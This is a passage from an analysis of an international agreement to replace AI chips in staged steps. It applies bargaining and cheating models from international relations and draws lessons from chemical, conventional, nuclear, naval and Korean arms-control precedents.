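Suppose B's chance of winning a war dips from 0.40 to 0.25 for one period, then returns to 0.40. A's chance rises from 0.60 to 0.75, then falls back. If A fights during the dip, it can expect 0.70 of the prize. If it waits, it can get at most 0.685, even if B gives it the whole prize during the dip and favourable terms afterwards, so A attacks. B can work this out in advance, and a war during the dip would be worth only 0.20 to it, so it refuses to shut down the chips. If B's chance instead dips by four points, to 0.36, A can expect 0.59 from fighting. It can get 0.595 by waiting, even if B dictates terms after recovering,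 so the replacement can go ahead.

The example suggests that a temporary disadvantage is more likely to break the deal than to start a war. Germany could stop Russia from growing stronger only by force, but B can avoid a weakness caused by the treaty by refusing the next step. The two sides can also renegotiate the step's size and timing. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give up or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He offers the same interpretation of the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too.

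A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Powell points out that a state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. With the costs used above, no peace is stable if a state's chance of winning is more than 10 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. A schedule that took one side's network defences offline during a known week might create an advantage that large. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

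A war cost of 0.05 is far too low for two nuclear powers. If the cost were above 0.40, B would expect to lose more than it gained from fighting, however the balance of compute shifted. The early Cold War supports this to some extent. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment. The United States never started one, although its nuclear advantage was shrinking.

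Small losses are more realistic for a state that leaves the agreement and races ahead without starting a war. Powell's argument covers any way of locking in a larger share that involves losses, including coups and civil wars, so it can also cover such a breakout. A state would lose far less from a breakout than from a nuclear war, and a government that believed in the power of advanced AI might expect to gain almost as much from it as from a victory. The step-size condition is therefore more useful for judging when a state would abandon the replacement than when it would launch missiles.

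### Losing ground without a war

Even if every step is small enough to prevent a war, one side can still lose. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory repeatedly. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each state holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. As long as the odds change smoothly with territory, the states never fight, but the proposing state can use "salami tactics", taking too little in each round for the other to go to war over it.

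In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. With the same discount factor and cost of war as before, each slice is half a percent of the total. A state that starts with 40% loses everything in about 80 rounds, and it would never do better by fighting.

Other outcomes are possible, depending on how much territory affects a state's chance of winning. If an extra percentage point of territory adds less than a point to that chance, the process tends towards a stable and fairly even division. If it adds half a point, for instance, the process stops with the proposing state holding 60% and the other 40%. If it adds more than a point, the state that starts out larger generally takes all of the smaller one's territory.

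Compute is like territory in that a state that gains some is in a stronger position to negotiate the next step. If AI speeds up AI research, small leads may grow, as in the version where the larger state wins everything. If nuclear weapons protect the weaker state whatever happens to its datacenters, the result should be closer to the stable division. In either case, peace could hold while the balance shifts, because B could accept a series of slightly unfavourable steps, each too small to justify leaving, and finish the replacement much weaker than it began. One safeguard would be to measure every step against the baseline count, the inventory agreed at the start, rather than against the result of the previous step.

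In Fearon's model, war again becomes the outcome when a small concession suddenly shifts the odds of winning, as losing a river or mountain pass might. Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, which led to the Winter War, fits this pattern. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

In the model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states care strongly about the future. Powell objects that this result depends on an assumption under which patient states lose almost nothing by fighting. If war instead destroys a tenth of the benefits for good, only a jump of at least 11 points is sure to cause fighting. Replacing hardware might produce a jump that large if a single batch included the only cluster able to train a leading model.

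### When secret cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie model a different temptation. Two states are already in an agreement on AI, and each must decide whether to keep to it or to cheat secretly. When the cheating comes to light, the other side abandons the rules as well and an unrestricted race begins. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The 1 on the right is the value of a secure tie, in which both sides keep the agreement. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so U(W) = 1.5 means a state values victory 50% more than a secure tie. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a destructive war or the loss of human control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to cheat wins if no catastrophe occurs. It is near 0.5 if the other side detects the cheating at once, and higher if the cheater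 builds up a lead first. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of zero.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory, U(W), at 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe, P(doom), at 0.1. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, which might put victory at between 2 and 10, and a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, which would put it near 1. The probability of catastrophe is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74.

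That threshold depends heavily on how much a state values victory:

| U(W) | Threshold if P(doom) = 0.05 | Threshold if P(doom) = 0.10 | Threshold if P(doom) = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Cheating never pays |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Just under 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A government that values winning three times as much as a tie would cheat even if it expected its rival to notice immediately, unless it also thought a catastrophe quite likely. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, it would cheat once it valued winning more than about 2.2 times as much as a tie. No inspection system could deter it, because even instant detection would leave it with an even chance of winning.

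The paper also misstates the condition under which cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning. It says P(doom) must be greater than 1 ÷ U(W), but the inequality gives 1 − (1 ÷ U(W)). The risk of catastrophe must therefore exceed one in three, rather than two in three, when U(W) = 1.5, and three in four, rather than one in four, when U(W) = 4.

Aarne and Petrie list several limits of their model. It treats conquest by a human rival and destruction by AI as equally bad, but governments would probably prefer conquest, so the model makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold in the main example would drop from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats victory and catastrophe as all-or-nothing, although more complicated outcomes can be expressed as equivalent probabilities. It allows only full compliance or full defection,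 whereas real states could refuse one inspection or quietly study how to defeat the monitoring devices. And it implies that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a state certain to win the race would not cheat, but such a state could give up part of its lead to make its AI development safer. Aarne and Petrie expect their main conclusions to hold despite these complications.

A state may also cheat because it suspects that its rival will. The game is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both players only if each expects the other to cooperate. Suppose the first cheater wins 65% of the time, well below the threshold, and each side has a 50% chance of winning if both cheat at once. Against an honest rival, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and cheating is worth 0.88. If the rival is about to cheat, those values are 0.47 and 0.68. A state therefore does better by cheating if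 it thinks its rival is more than about 38% likely to cheat.

During a staged replacement, the chance that the first side to cheat would win would vary from step to step. It might be 0.60 when both sides have all their chips running and 0.76 while one of them has a large batch switched off. With the main example's values, the agreement would be stable at the beginning and end of the step but not in the middle. The steps therefore have to keep the temptation to cheat below the threshold at the worst moment, not just on average.

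### Who would join

The same model can describe the decision to enter an agreement. Suppose A leads and has an 80% chance of winning a race. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to A and 0.27 to B, while an enforced tie is worth 1 to each. Moving from a race to a tie would therefore gain B 0.73 and lose A 0.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. If the two states measure value in the same way, B could give A the 0.08 it needs and still be far better off. A might also join without concessions if it took the risks more seriously, since at an 80% chance of winning it prefers the tie once it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

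The AI Futures Project relies on a similar argument in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for a slowdown agreement. The plan assumes that by 2029 the United States will have a significant and growing lead, which gives China a strong reason to negotiate. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China would see the lead that way. It puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, drones, industrial robots and much else. The American lead might shrink or might not be decisive, and even if it were decisive, Chinese leaders might not believe it. They would be unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat they did not expect.

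A member of the plan's team replied that if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind generally gains more from a deal.

The model supports part of this reply. If China thought its chance of winning was 50%, racing would be worth only 0.675 to it, so it would still prefer an equal tie. Its confidence would mainly reduce what it was willing to concede. The difficulty is greater when both sides are optimistic. If the United States put its own chance at 80% and China put its own at 70%, China would gain only 0.055 from a tie, less than the 0.08 that the United States would demand.

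Such a combination is plausible. Fearon recounts that before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake without revealing its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely announced its strength. Governments with secret AI systems would have the same trouble proving how strong they were.

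The critique is more convincing about the burdens of the agreement itself. The model gives a tie a value of 1 and leaves out the burden on a government of admitting foreign inspectors or giving its rival a means of disabling its datacenters. At even odds, China would refuse if these burdens exceeded about a third of the agreement's value. The critique adds that *AI 2040: Plan A* has no way for the two governments to settle disputes beyond bargaining and threats, which would make both more reluctant to sign. The team replies that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a better design.

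The obvious objection for the United States is that it would be giving up a lead that Anthropic, for one, wants it to lock in. An agreement that held the ratio between the two sides constant would preserve more of that lead than one that moved them towards equality, so it would need fewer Chinese concessions. An American government that expected its lead to shrink anyway would also have a reason to trade it for good terms while it was still valuable.

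Those terms raise the commitment problem again. If China promised later concessions in exchange for American restraint now, it could break the promise once the gap had narrowed. The United States would have reason to demand the concessions early, or to insist on tying each one to an American step that it could withhold.

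## Arms reductions carried out in balanced stages

Negotiators have tied concessions together in this way for decades. In the summer of 1961, John McCloy of the United States and Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union worked out a joint statement of principles for disarmament, which the United Nations published. The statement called for complete disarmament in an agreed sequence of stages, each with a time limit, and no stage could begin until inspectors had verified the one before. The measures also had to be balanced so that no state or group of states could gain a military advantage at any stage.

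The principles committed nobody to anything. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a colleague by telephone that the text was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. McCloy had also dropped a sentence that would have had inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, because the Soviet side would not accept it. Without such checks, inspectors could watch a state scrap a thousand missiles and not know how many it had left. In 1962 the American *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* repeated the rule about military advantage almost word for word. The Soviet Union also proposed a draft treaty that year, but neither plan became a treaty.

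The rule also leaves open what counts as an advantage. Suppose A has 100 missiles and B has 40. If each destroys 30, A has 70 left and B only 10. If each destroys 30%, B still has 40% as many as A. If A alone comes down to 40, the two are equal and A has lost its lead. Four later agreements settled the question in different ways:

| Agreement | Deadlines | Rule for matching the sides |
|---|---|---|
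| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | 1% destroyed after 3 years, 20% after 5, 45% after 7, 100% after 10 | Equal percentages of unequal stocks |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (in force 1992) | 25% of the excess removed after 16 months, 60% after 28, 100% after 40 | Equal final ceilings for two alliances |
| START I (in force 1994) | Lower ceilings after 3, 5 and 7 years | Equal ceilings at the end of every phase |
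| Florence Agreement (in force 1996) | 20% or 40% of the excess removed by the end of 1996, all of it by the end of October 1997 | Unequal ceilings in a fixed ratio |

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the convention's annex on verification, gives the order of destruction. That order takes account of states' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" and is based on "the principle of levelling out". The annex doesn't define levelling out, but the term most naturally means that unequal stocks should converge as they shrink, and the deadlines would have had that effect.

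Russia declared 39,967 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States declared 27,769 tons in the most dangerous category, according to OPCW figures reported by the Arms Control Association. If both had kept to the schedule, the gap between them would have fallen from about 12,200 tons to 6,700 at the 45% deadline and then to zero. The American stock would have stayed at 69% of the Russian one until both were gone. Equal percentage cuts therefore shrink the gap while keeping the ratio constant. If two unequal states both doubled their compute, the ratio would also stay constant, but the gap would double.

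The schedule started slowly, partly to let states gain experience gradually. They had two years to finish testing their first destruction plant and another year to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons, and they could leave 55% for the last three years. They had to destroy the less dangerous chemicals, unfilled munitions and specialised equipment in equal annual amounts by the end of the fifth year. A state would therefore lose some of its means of using chemical weapons while it still had most of its nerve agents.

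Russia missed its first deadline for destroying chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Brugger (2000), in *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia*, reported that the other members let it combine the 1% due in April 2000 with the 20% due two years later. By September 2003 it had destroyed only 1.1%, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By then, foreign donors had committed about $585 million to the Russian programme, while Russia had spent about $95 million.

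The United States had destroyed about 23% of its stockpile and met its first two deadlines well ahead of time, its government noted in *U.S. Asks For Extension of Chemical Weapons Destruction Deadline*. But it too was running into trouble, and asked to move its deadline for destroying 45% from April 2004 to December 2007. When the ten years ran out in April 2007, only about a quarter of the world's declared stocks had been destroyed, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011).

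Russia and the United States both obtained the longest extension the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, to April 2012, and both missed it. The OPCW (2017) announced on September 27, 2017 that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed on July 7, 2023 that the United States had done the same. Russia finished ten years after the original deadline and the United States sixteen.

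The two countries also fell badly out of step in destroying their chemical weapons. At the start, Russia had about 1.4 tons for every American ton. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90% of its stock and Russia 60%, by the OPCW's count, which left Russia with nearly six tons for every American ton. A principle of undiminished security was supposed to prevent this kind of shift. Neither government seems to have tried to exploit it, probably because both had nuclear weapons and neither planned to rely on chemical ones. The case shows that a large imbalance can be harmless when the weapons no longer matter much to their owners, but AI does matter to both governments.

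The convention had no remedy when states fell out of step with each other, because it dealt with each state's delays separately. A state that expected to miss an interim deadline had to apply at least 180 days ahead, and it still had to catch up by the next one. Its delay gave no other state the right to slow down. The Arms Control Association reported that in December 2011 the members recorded that the delays had reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the states concerned.

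The reasons were mostly practical. Russia lacked money and destruction plants, and people living near US storage sites objected to incineration. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) quotes the head of the citizens' commission in Kentucky, who thought the hardest part had been persuading the military to give up incineration for chemical neutralisation.

A hardware replacement could stall in the same way without either side acting in bad faith, for instance if one side's factories couldn't make enough monitored chips. Tying each batch to the completion of the other side's previous batch would be safer than tying it to a date. Before either state shuts down anything it relies on, both should also prove on a very small batch that they can do the work, which was the purpose of the 1% stage.

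### Tanks and aircraft in Europe

Sixteen members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty in November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, it limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could have more than about a third of the combined total. Tighter limits applied in the centre of the continent, where each alliance could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. The limits were meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022).

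The percentages in the schedule applied to each state's excess over its ceiling, which the treaty calls its reduction liability. Suppose A has 100 tanks, B has 40 and both must end with no more than 40. A has an excess of 60, so it must cut to 85 tanks after 16 months, 64 after 28 months and 40 after 40 months, while B removes nothing. B's tank count rises from 40% of A's to 47%, then 63%, then 100%. The weaker side gains relative strength at every deadline, which gives the stronger side little reason to sign.

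The Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings under the CFE Treaty even though the Warsaw Pact had to destroy over 34,600 weapons while NATO's forces were little affected. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, says this outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. A leading state that still expects to compete, as the United States does in AI, would be much less likely to accept equal ceilings.

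Two details of the schedule are useful for replacing hardware. The percentages applied to each category separately, so a state could not scrap its surplus artillery first and keep all its surplus tanks until the end. The commentary *Article VI* explains that the final ceilings did not apply until month 40. Until then, a state only had to remove the required share of its excess.

Each state declared its weapons when it signed the treaty. Inspectors had the first 120 days after the treaty entered into force to check the declarations, and during that time no state could carry out reductions at more than two sites at once. Each state had to calculate its excess from its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were larger, so moving tanks away between those dates would not have reduced the number it had to destroy.

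While the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was still being negotiated, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals. This broke no rule, and the weapons did not count under the treaty because they were outside the area it covered when it was signed. Western governments objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union promised in a separate pledge to destroy or convert some of the equipment it had moved.

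By the time the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came into force in 1992, the Warsaw Pact had broken up and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Its successor states took over its obligations, and by November 1995 the parties had removed some 50,000 weapons. Russia, then fighting in Chechnya, still exceeded its limits on the northern and southern flanks, and the parties redrew the flank zones in 1996. Because only one alliance was left, the reductions are weak evidence of whether staged cuts could keep two hostile alliances in balance.

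The shipments across the Urals are the more useful precedent. Chips are much easier to move than tanks, and a state that expected a baseline count of AI chips could send its chips to friendly countries beforehand, or have companies there buy them in the first place. The count would have to cover a state's chips wherever they are. It should also start from factory and sales records that predate the talks, so that the state still has to explain any chip missing from the declared sites.

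### Long-range nuclear weapons

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, set limits on what each side could still have at the end of each phase. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives these ceilings for each country:

| | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
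| Warheads attributed to them | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Of these, warheads on missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Under this system, compliance depended on how many weapons a state still had, not how many it had destroyed. Each ceiling also continued to apply after its deadline, so a state could not dip below it for an inspection and then build up again. The schedule was stricter for the Soviet SS-18, a very large missile that especially worried American planners. In a side letter, the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers in each of the seven years, which would bring it down to the 154 heavy missiles that the treaty allowed, according to the summary *START* (1991). The annual quota kept it from leaving its most threatening weapons until last.

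The counting rules favoured things that inspectors could see. If a crew took a missile out of its silo but left it at the base, the silo still counted as full. Each type of weapon counted as a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft, while a bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one. Both sides knew that these figures did not measure military power exactly, but accepted them because they were easier to check than exact figures.

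The Soviet Union dissolved within five months of signing START I. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its successor states joined the treaty through an additional protocol and arranged for their nuclear warheads to be moved to Russia or destroyed. The treaty did not take effect until December 1994, and the United States and Russia had both met the final ceilings when the seven years ended in December 2001. START I has the best record of the four, although relations between the two countries were also far better in those years than when the negotiations began.

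The same method could limit the legacy compute each state still has at the end of each step. If monitored chips block forbidden work, breakout capability depends on this remaining compute. Two superpowers with roughly equal arsenals could easily agree on equal ceilings, but A and B could not. If A starts with 100 units of legacy compute and B with 40, and the ceilings are 60, then 30, then zero, A must give up 40 units in the first step and B none, so B's breakout capability would rise from 40% of A's to 67%. After the second step it would reach 100%. Separate ceilings of 60 for A and 24 for B, then 30 and 12, would keep it at 40%.

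The rule on empty silos could also apply to datacenters. A datacenter hall whose old chips are stored next door could be running again within weeks, so it should count as full until inspectors have seen the chips destroyed or put under seal.

### The former Yugoslavia

The Florence Agreement is the least known of the four, but it comes closest to a staged replacement between unequal rivals. The 1995 peace deal that ended the war in Bosnia gave the former enemies 180 days to negotiate limits on the same five types of weapon as the CFE Treaty. If they failed, a formula would apply automatically. The Office of the High Representative's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization* gives the formula as a ratio of 5:2:2 for Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia, based roughly on population.

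Yugoslavia could keep 75% of its existing weapons. Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30% of the Yugoslav total. Two thirds of Bosnia's share went to the Federation, the part of the country run by Bosniaks and Croats, and one third to Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb part. The agreement that they signed in June 1996 broadly followed the formula. The parties kept their declarations secret, but the Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord* compares the ceilings with outside estimates for 1995:

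| | Tanks in 1995 | Tank ceiling | Artillery in 1995 | Artillery ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 1,300 | 1,025 | 4,000 | 3,750 |
| Croatia | 400 | 410 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Federation | 135 | 273 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Republika Srpska | 330 | 137 | 1,600 | 500 |

Inside Bosnia, these ceilings reversed the balance in tanks, from more than two to one in the Bosnian Serbs' favour to two to one in the Federation's. As the Bosnian Serbs scrapped tanks, an American-led programme called "train and equip" supplied the Federation with $250 million worth of arms, including 45 tanks and 80 armoured personnel carriers.

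Most of America's European allies opposed the programme. Critics feared that the Federation would end up with a better army and use it once the peacekeepers had left. James Pardew, the American official in charge, replied that the Bosnian Serbs still had the advantage because of their close ties to Serbia, and that equipment was "only so much metal" to soldiers who couldn't use it. Part of the dispute was over whether to count neighbouring countries. The Bosnian Serbs and Yugoslavia were allowed 1,162 tanks between them, against 683 for the Federation and Croatia.

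The schedule allowed four months for checking the baseline and twelve for the reductions. By January 1, 1997, each party had to remove 40% of its excess aircraft, helicopters and artillery, but only 20% of its excess tanks and armoured vehicles, according to the report that Boutros-Ghali passed to the Security Council (*Letter dated 17 June 1996 from the Secretary-General*, 1996).

The first phase went wrong because of a loophole in the counting rules. Like the CFE Treaty, the agreement exempted some weapons, such as those in museums, used for research or awaiting export. Hartmann (1998) recounts in *Regional Arms Control in Europe* that Republika Srpska claimed such exemptions for more than 1,000 weapons. This left it with 45 to destroy in the first phase, while the Federation had about 780.

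Correcting this took strong outside pressure. In December 1996 the countries paying for Bosnia's reconstruction made their aid conditional on satisfactory compliance. In January 1997 the parties agreed to cap the main exemptions at 5% of each party's weapons, and by late February Republika Srpska had declared almost 1,000 more weapons. From June the cap covered every kind of exemption. NATO-led peacekeepers had their own figures on the Bosnian armies' weapons, so outsiders could compare the declarations with those figures.

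After that, the reductions went quickly. By October 31, 1997, the parties had destroyed close to 6,600 weapons, more than 5,700 of them artillery pieces, and inspectors had made 185 visits, according to the OSCE's *Arms reduction period ends for former warring Yugoslav republics* (1997). The agreement is still in force. *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* (Djokic, 2025) found that the parties had applied it without interruption except in spring 1999, when Yugoslavia suspended it during NATO's bombing campaign. All the parties have stayed well below their ceilings, but Djokic cautions that small military budgets may explain this as well as the agreement does.

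The Florence Agreement raised the weaker side's military strength as well as lowering the stronger side's, and it tied the two together. Pardew stressed that arms deliveries to the Federation would continue only if it complied. Hartmann adds that the Federation promised to scrap more of its old weapons as new artillery arrived, which amounts to a small staged replacement. In a deal on AI hardware, the United States could similarly supply monitored chips to China as China retired its legacy ones, and stop deliveries if China stopped retiring them. This would help with a shortage of Chinese replacement chips, though China would have to trust chips designed by its rival. But in Bosnia, outsiders had troops in place and money that both sides needed, and nobody has similar leverage over the United States or China.

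### How AI chips differ from weapons

These agreements removed weapons that inspectors could count and that had little use outside war. By contrast, if a government orders a company to switch off 100,000 AI chips, it will disrupt hospitals, banks and software firms, and the company will want compensation. Each side would therefore have an economic reason to delay and ask for exemptions, in addition to any military one. The Bosnian Serbs claimed a thousand exemptions even though their weapons had no commercial use. Most AI chips are in commercial use, so disputes over which ones to count would be far harder to settle.

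Apart from the reductions, the stock of weapons also stayed fairly stable. At its recent rate of growth, global AI compute would increase almost fivefold over the 16 months of the Florence Agreement and more than fiftyfold over the 40 months of the CFE schedule. By the end of a 40-month replacement, the chips in the original baseline count would make up less than 2% of the total. A state could meet every target for its legacy chips while the balance depended almost entirely on chips installed since that count. The count therefore has to include new chips from the first day, and the stages have to be much faster than those in any of these four treaties.

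The Florence Agreement let each party improve the quality of its forces by equipping and training them as it liked within the ceilings, which critics considered its basic flaw. Croatia's foreign minister saw this as an attraction. On the day of the deal, the news agency Hina reported him saying that the agreement allowed Croatia to update its arms rather than disarm.

Armies take years to modernise, so modernisation had a limited effect on the balance during a 16-month reduction. AI hardware would improve with each batch, since an operator would rarely replace an old chip with one that was no faster. Disarmament shrinks both sides' stocks, so a 5% counting error involves fewer weapons every year. But replacement would leave both sides with more compute, so the same 5% error would hide more computing power at the end than at the beginning. The naval powers faced a slower version of this problem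 between the world wars, when they limited battleship tonnage but let each other replace old ships with new ones.

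## Replacing weapons and changing technologies under agreed limits

### Battleships

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to end a building race that was straining their budgets. The official American text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), records that they deposited their ratifications in August 1923. The treaty gave each navy a ceiling for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and limited each new ship to 35,000 tons:

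| | Ceiling in tons | Ships of 35,000 tons that would fill it | Share of the American ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 33% |

Japan accepted 60% partly because it expected to do worse in a race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. The treaty also banned new fortifications on many islands in the western Pacific. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight far from its dockyards, so 60% might be enough to deter an attack. China could reason the same way about AI. If King's projection of China's compute is right, even a guaranteed ratio of 10% would be better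 than what it has now.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty barred its five signatories, with a few exceptions, from starting new battleships for almost ten years. After this "building holiday" ended in November 1931, a navy could start building a replacement once the old ship was seventeen years old and finish it when the old ship reached twenty. Tables in the treaty listed, year by year, when each navy could start and complete new ships and which old ones it had to scrap in return. A government could change the order in which it scrapped its ships, but not the number scrapped in any year. It also had to give the other four the name of each ship it was replacing and the main dates in the construction of the new one.

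The owner had to start disabling the old ship by the day the new one was complete. It then had six months to remove the guns and other essential equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping the ship. A navy therefore never fell below its normal strength during a replacement, although it might have an extra ship for a few months. One extra ship added about 7% to a fleet of fifteen and 11% to Japan's nine.

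The treaty also required the owner to start disabling the old ship within four years of laying the new one's keel, even if the new ship was late and could not yet sail. Delays therefore weakened the owner's navy, and no government could keep an old ship indefinitely by citing problems with its replacement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose deadlines slipped by years, had no such rule. A similar deadline for legacy chips would remove the incentive to stall, but it would be hard on a state whose factories had fallen behind unintentionally. That state might leave the agreement rather than switch off chips it could not replace.

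The pairing worked in the few cases where the navies used it. The United States gave up the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware* in exchange for two new battleships, and Britain retired four old ships when it completed two new ones in 1927. The treaty also required the navies to scrap many ships at the outset. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a slide deck from a naval wargame publisher, puts the total at over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, many of them still under construction.

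The much larger round of replacements scheduled in the tables for the 1930s never took place. In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, the five powers agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships until the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also scrapped enough old ships to get down to 15, 15 and 9 capital ships early. The Washington treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can freeze a ratio for over a decade, but weak evidence that they can hold it steady while replacing most of their forces.

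Meanwhile, the competition moved to other kinds of ship. The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so every major navy began building them to the maximum size. Designers had to leave things out to stay within the weight limit, and France's first two "treaty cruisers" had practically no armour, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit, and no inspectors checked their weight. In 1930, eight years after the race in cruisers had begun, the London treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

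Aircraft carriers had tonnage ceilings from the start, but the treaty did not cover the quality of their aircraft. It also let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into carriers, and Japan used two of these in its attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. An agreement that capped only datacenter chips would probably push money in a similar way into better algorithms, chips just outside the definition and the drones that run on them. H100-equivalents are at least a better measure than tons, since they measure performance rather than size.

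By 1934 Japan's naval leaders no longer accepted the ratio. They asked for a common upper limit that would let Japan build as much as the United States, but the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. The next *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France concluded in 1936, limited battleship guns to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington Treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and later in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

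Leaving the Washington Treaty took two years and building the *Yamato* took four more, so Japan's rivals had time to respond. A state that left a hardware agreement could put its remaining legacy chips to forbidden use the same day. The treaty's pause in battleship building would also be harder to copy. Battleships lasted twenty years, so a navy could go a decade without new ones, but AI companies add chips so quickly that a freeze would cost them sales from the first quarter. However, a freeze covering only the months of the replacement would keep the baseline count meaningful.

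### Piece for piece in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 had a much stricter rule. Under subparagraph 13(d), neither side could bring additional weapons into Korea. Each could replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that were worn out, lost or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and type" (quoted in Time's *KOREA*). The rule was meant to keep the quantity and quality of each side's weapons at their level on the day of the ceasefire.

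Replacements could enter only through ten named ports, five in the North and five in the South. Inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia worked at these ports in mixed teams. Other teams stayed in reserve to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. All the teams reported to a supervisory commission of the same four countries, two chosen by each side.

The inspections failed within three years. Teams at the ports mostly saw what their hosts declared, while the North could bring in weapons from China by other routes. When the United Nations (UN) Command, the American-led force in the South, asked for an investigation elsewhere, the Northern authorities could delay the inspectors or restrict their movements. The Polish and Czechoslovak members rarely agreed with the Swedes and Swiss about what they had seen, so the commission often split two against two and could not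 reach a finding. The UN Command accused the North of bringing in hundreds of combat aircraft, many of them jets. South Koreans protested angrily against the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors, whom they regarded as spies.

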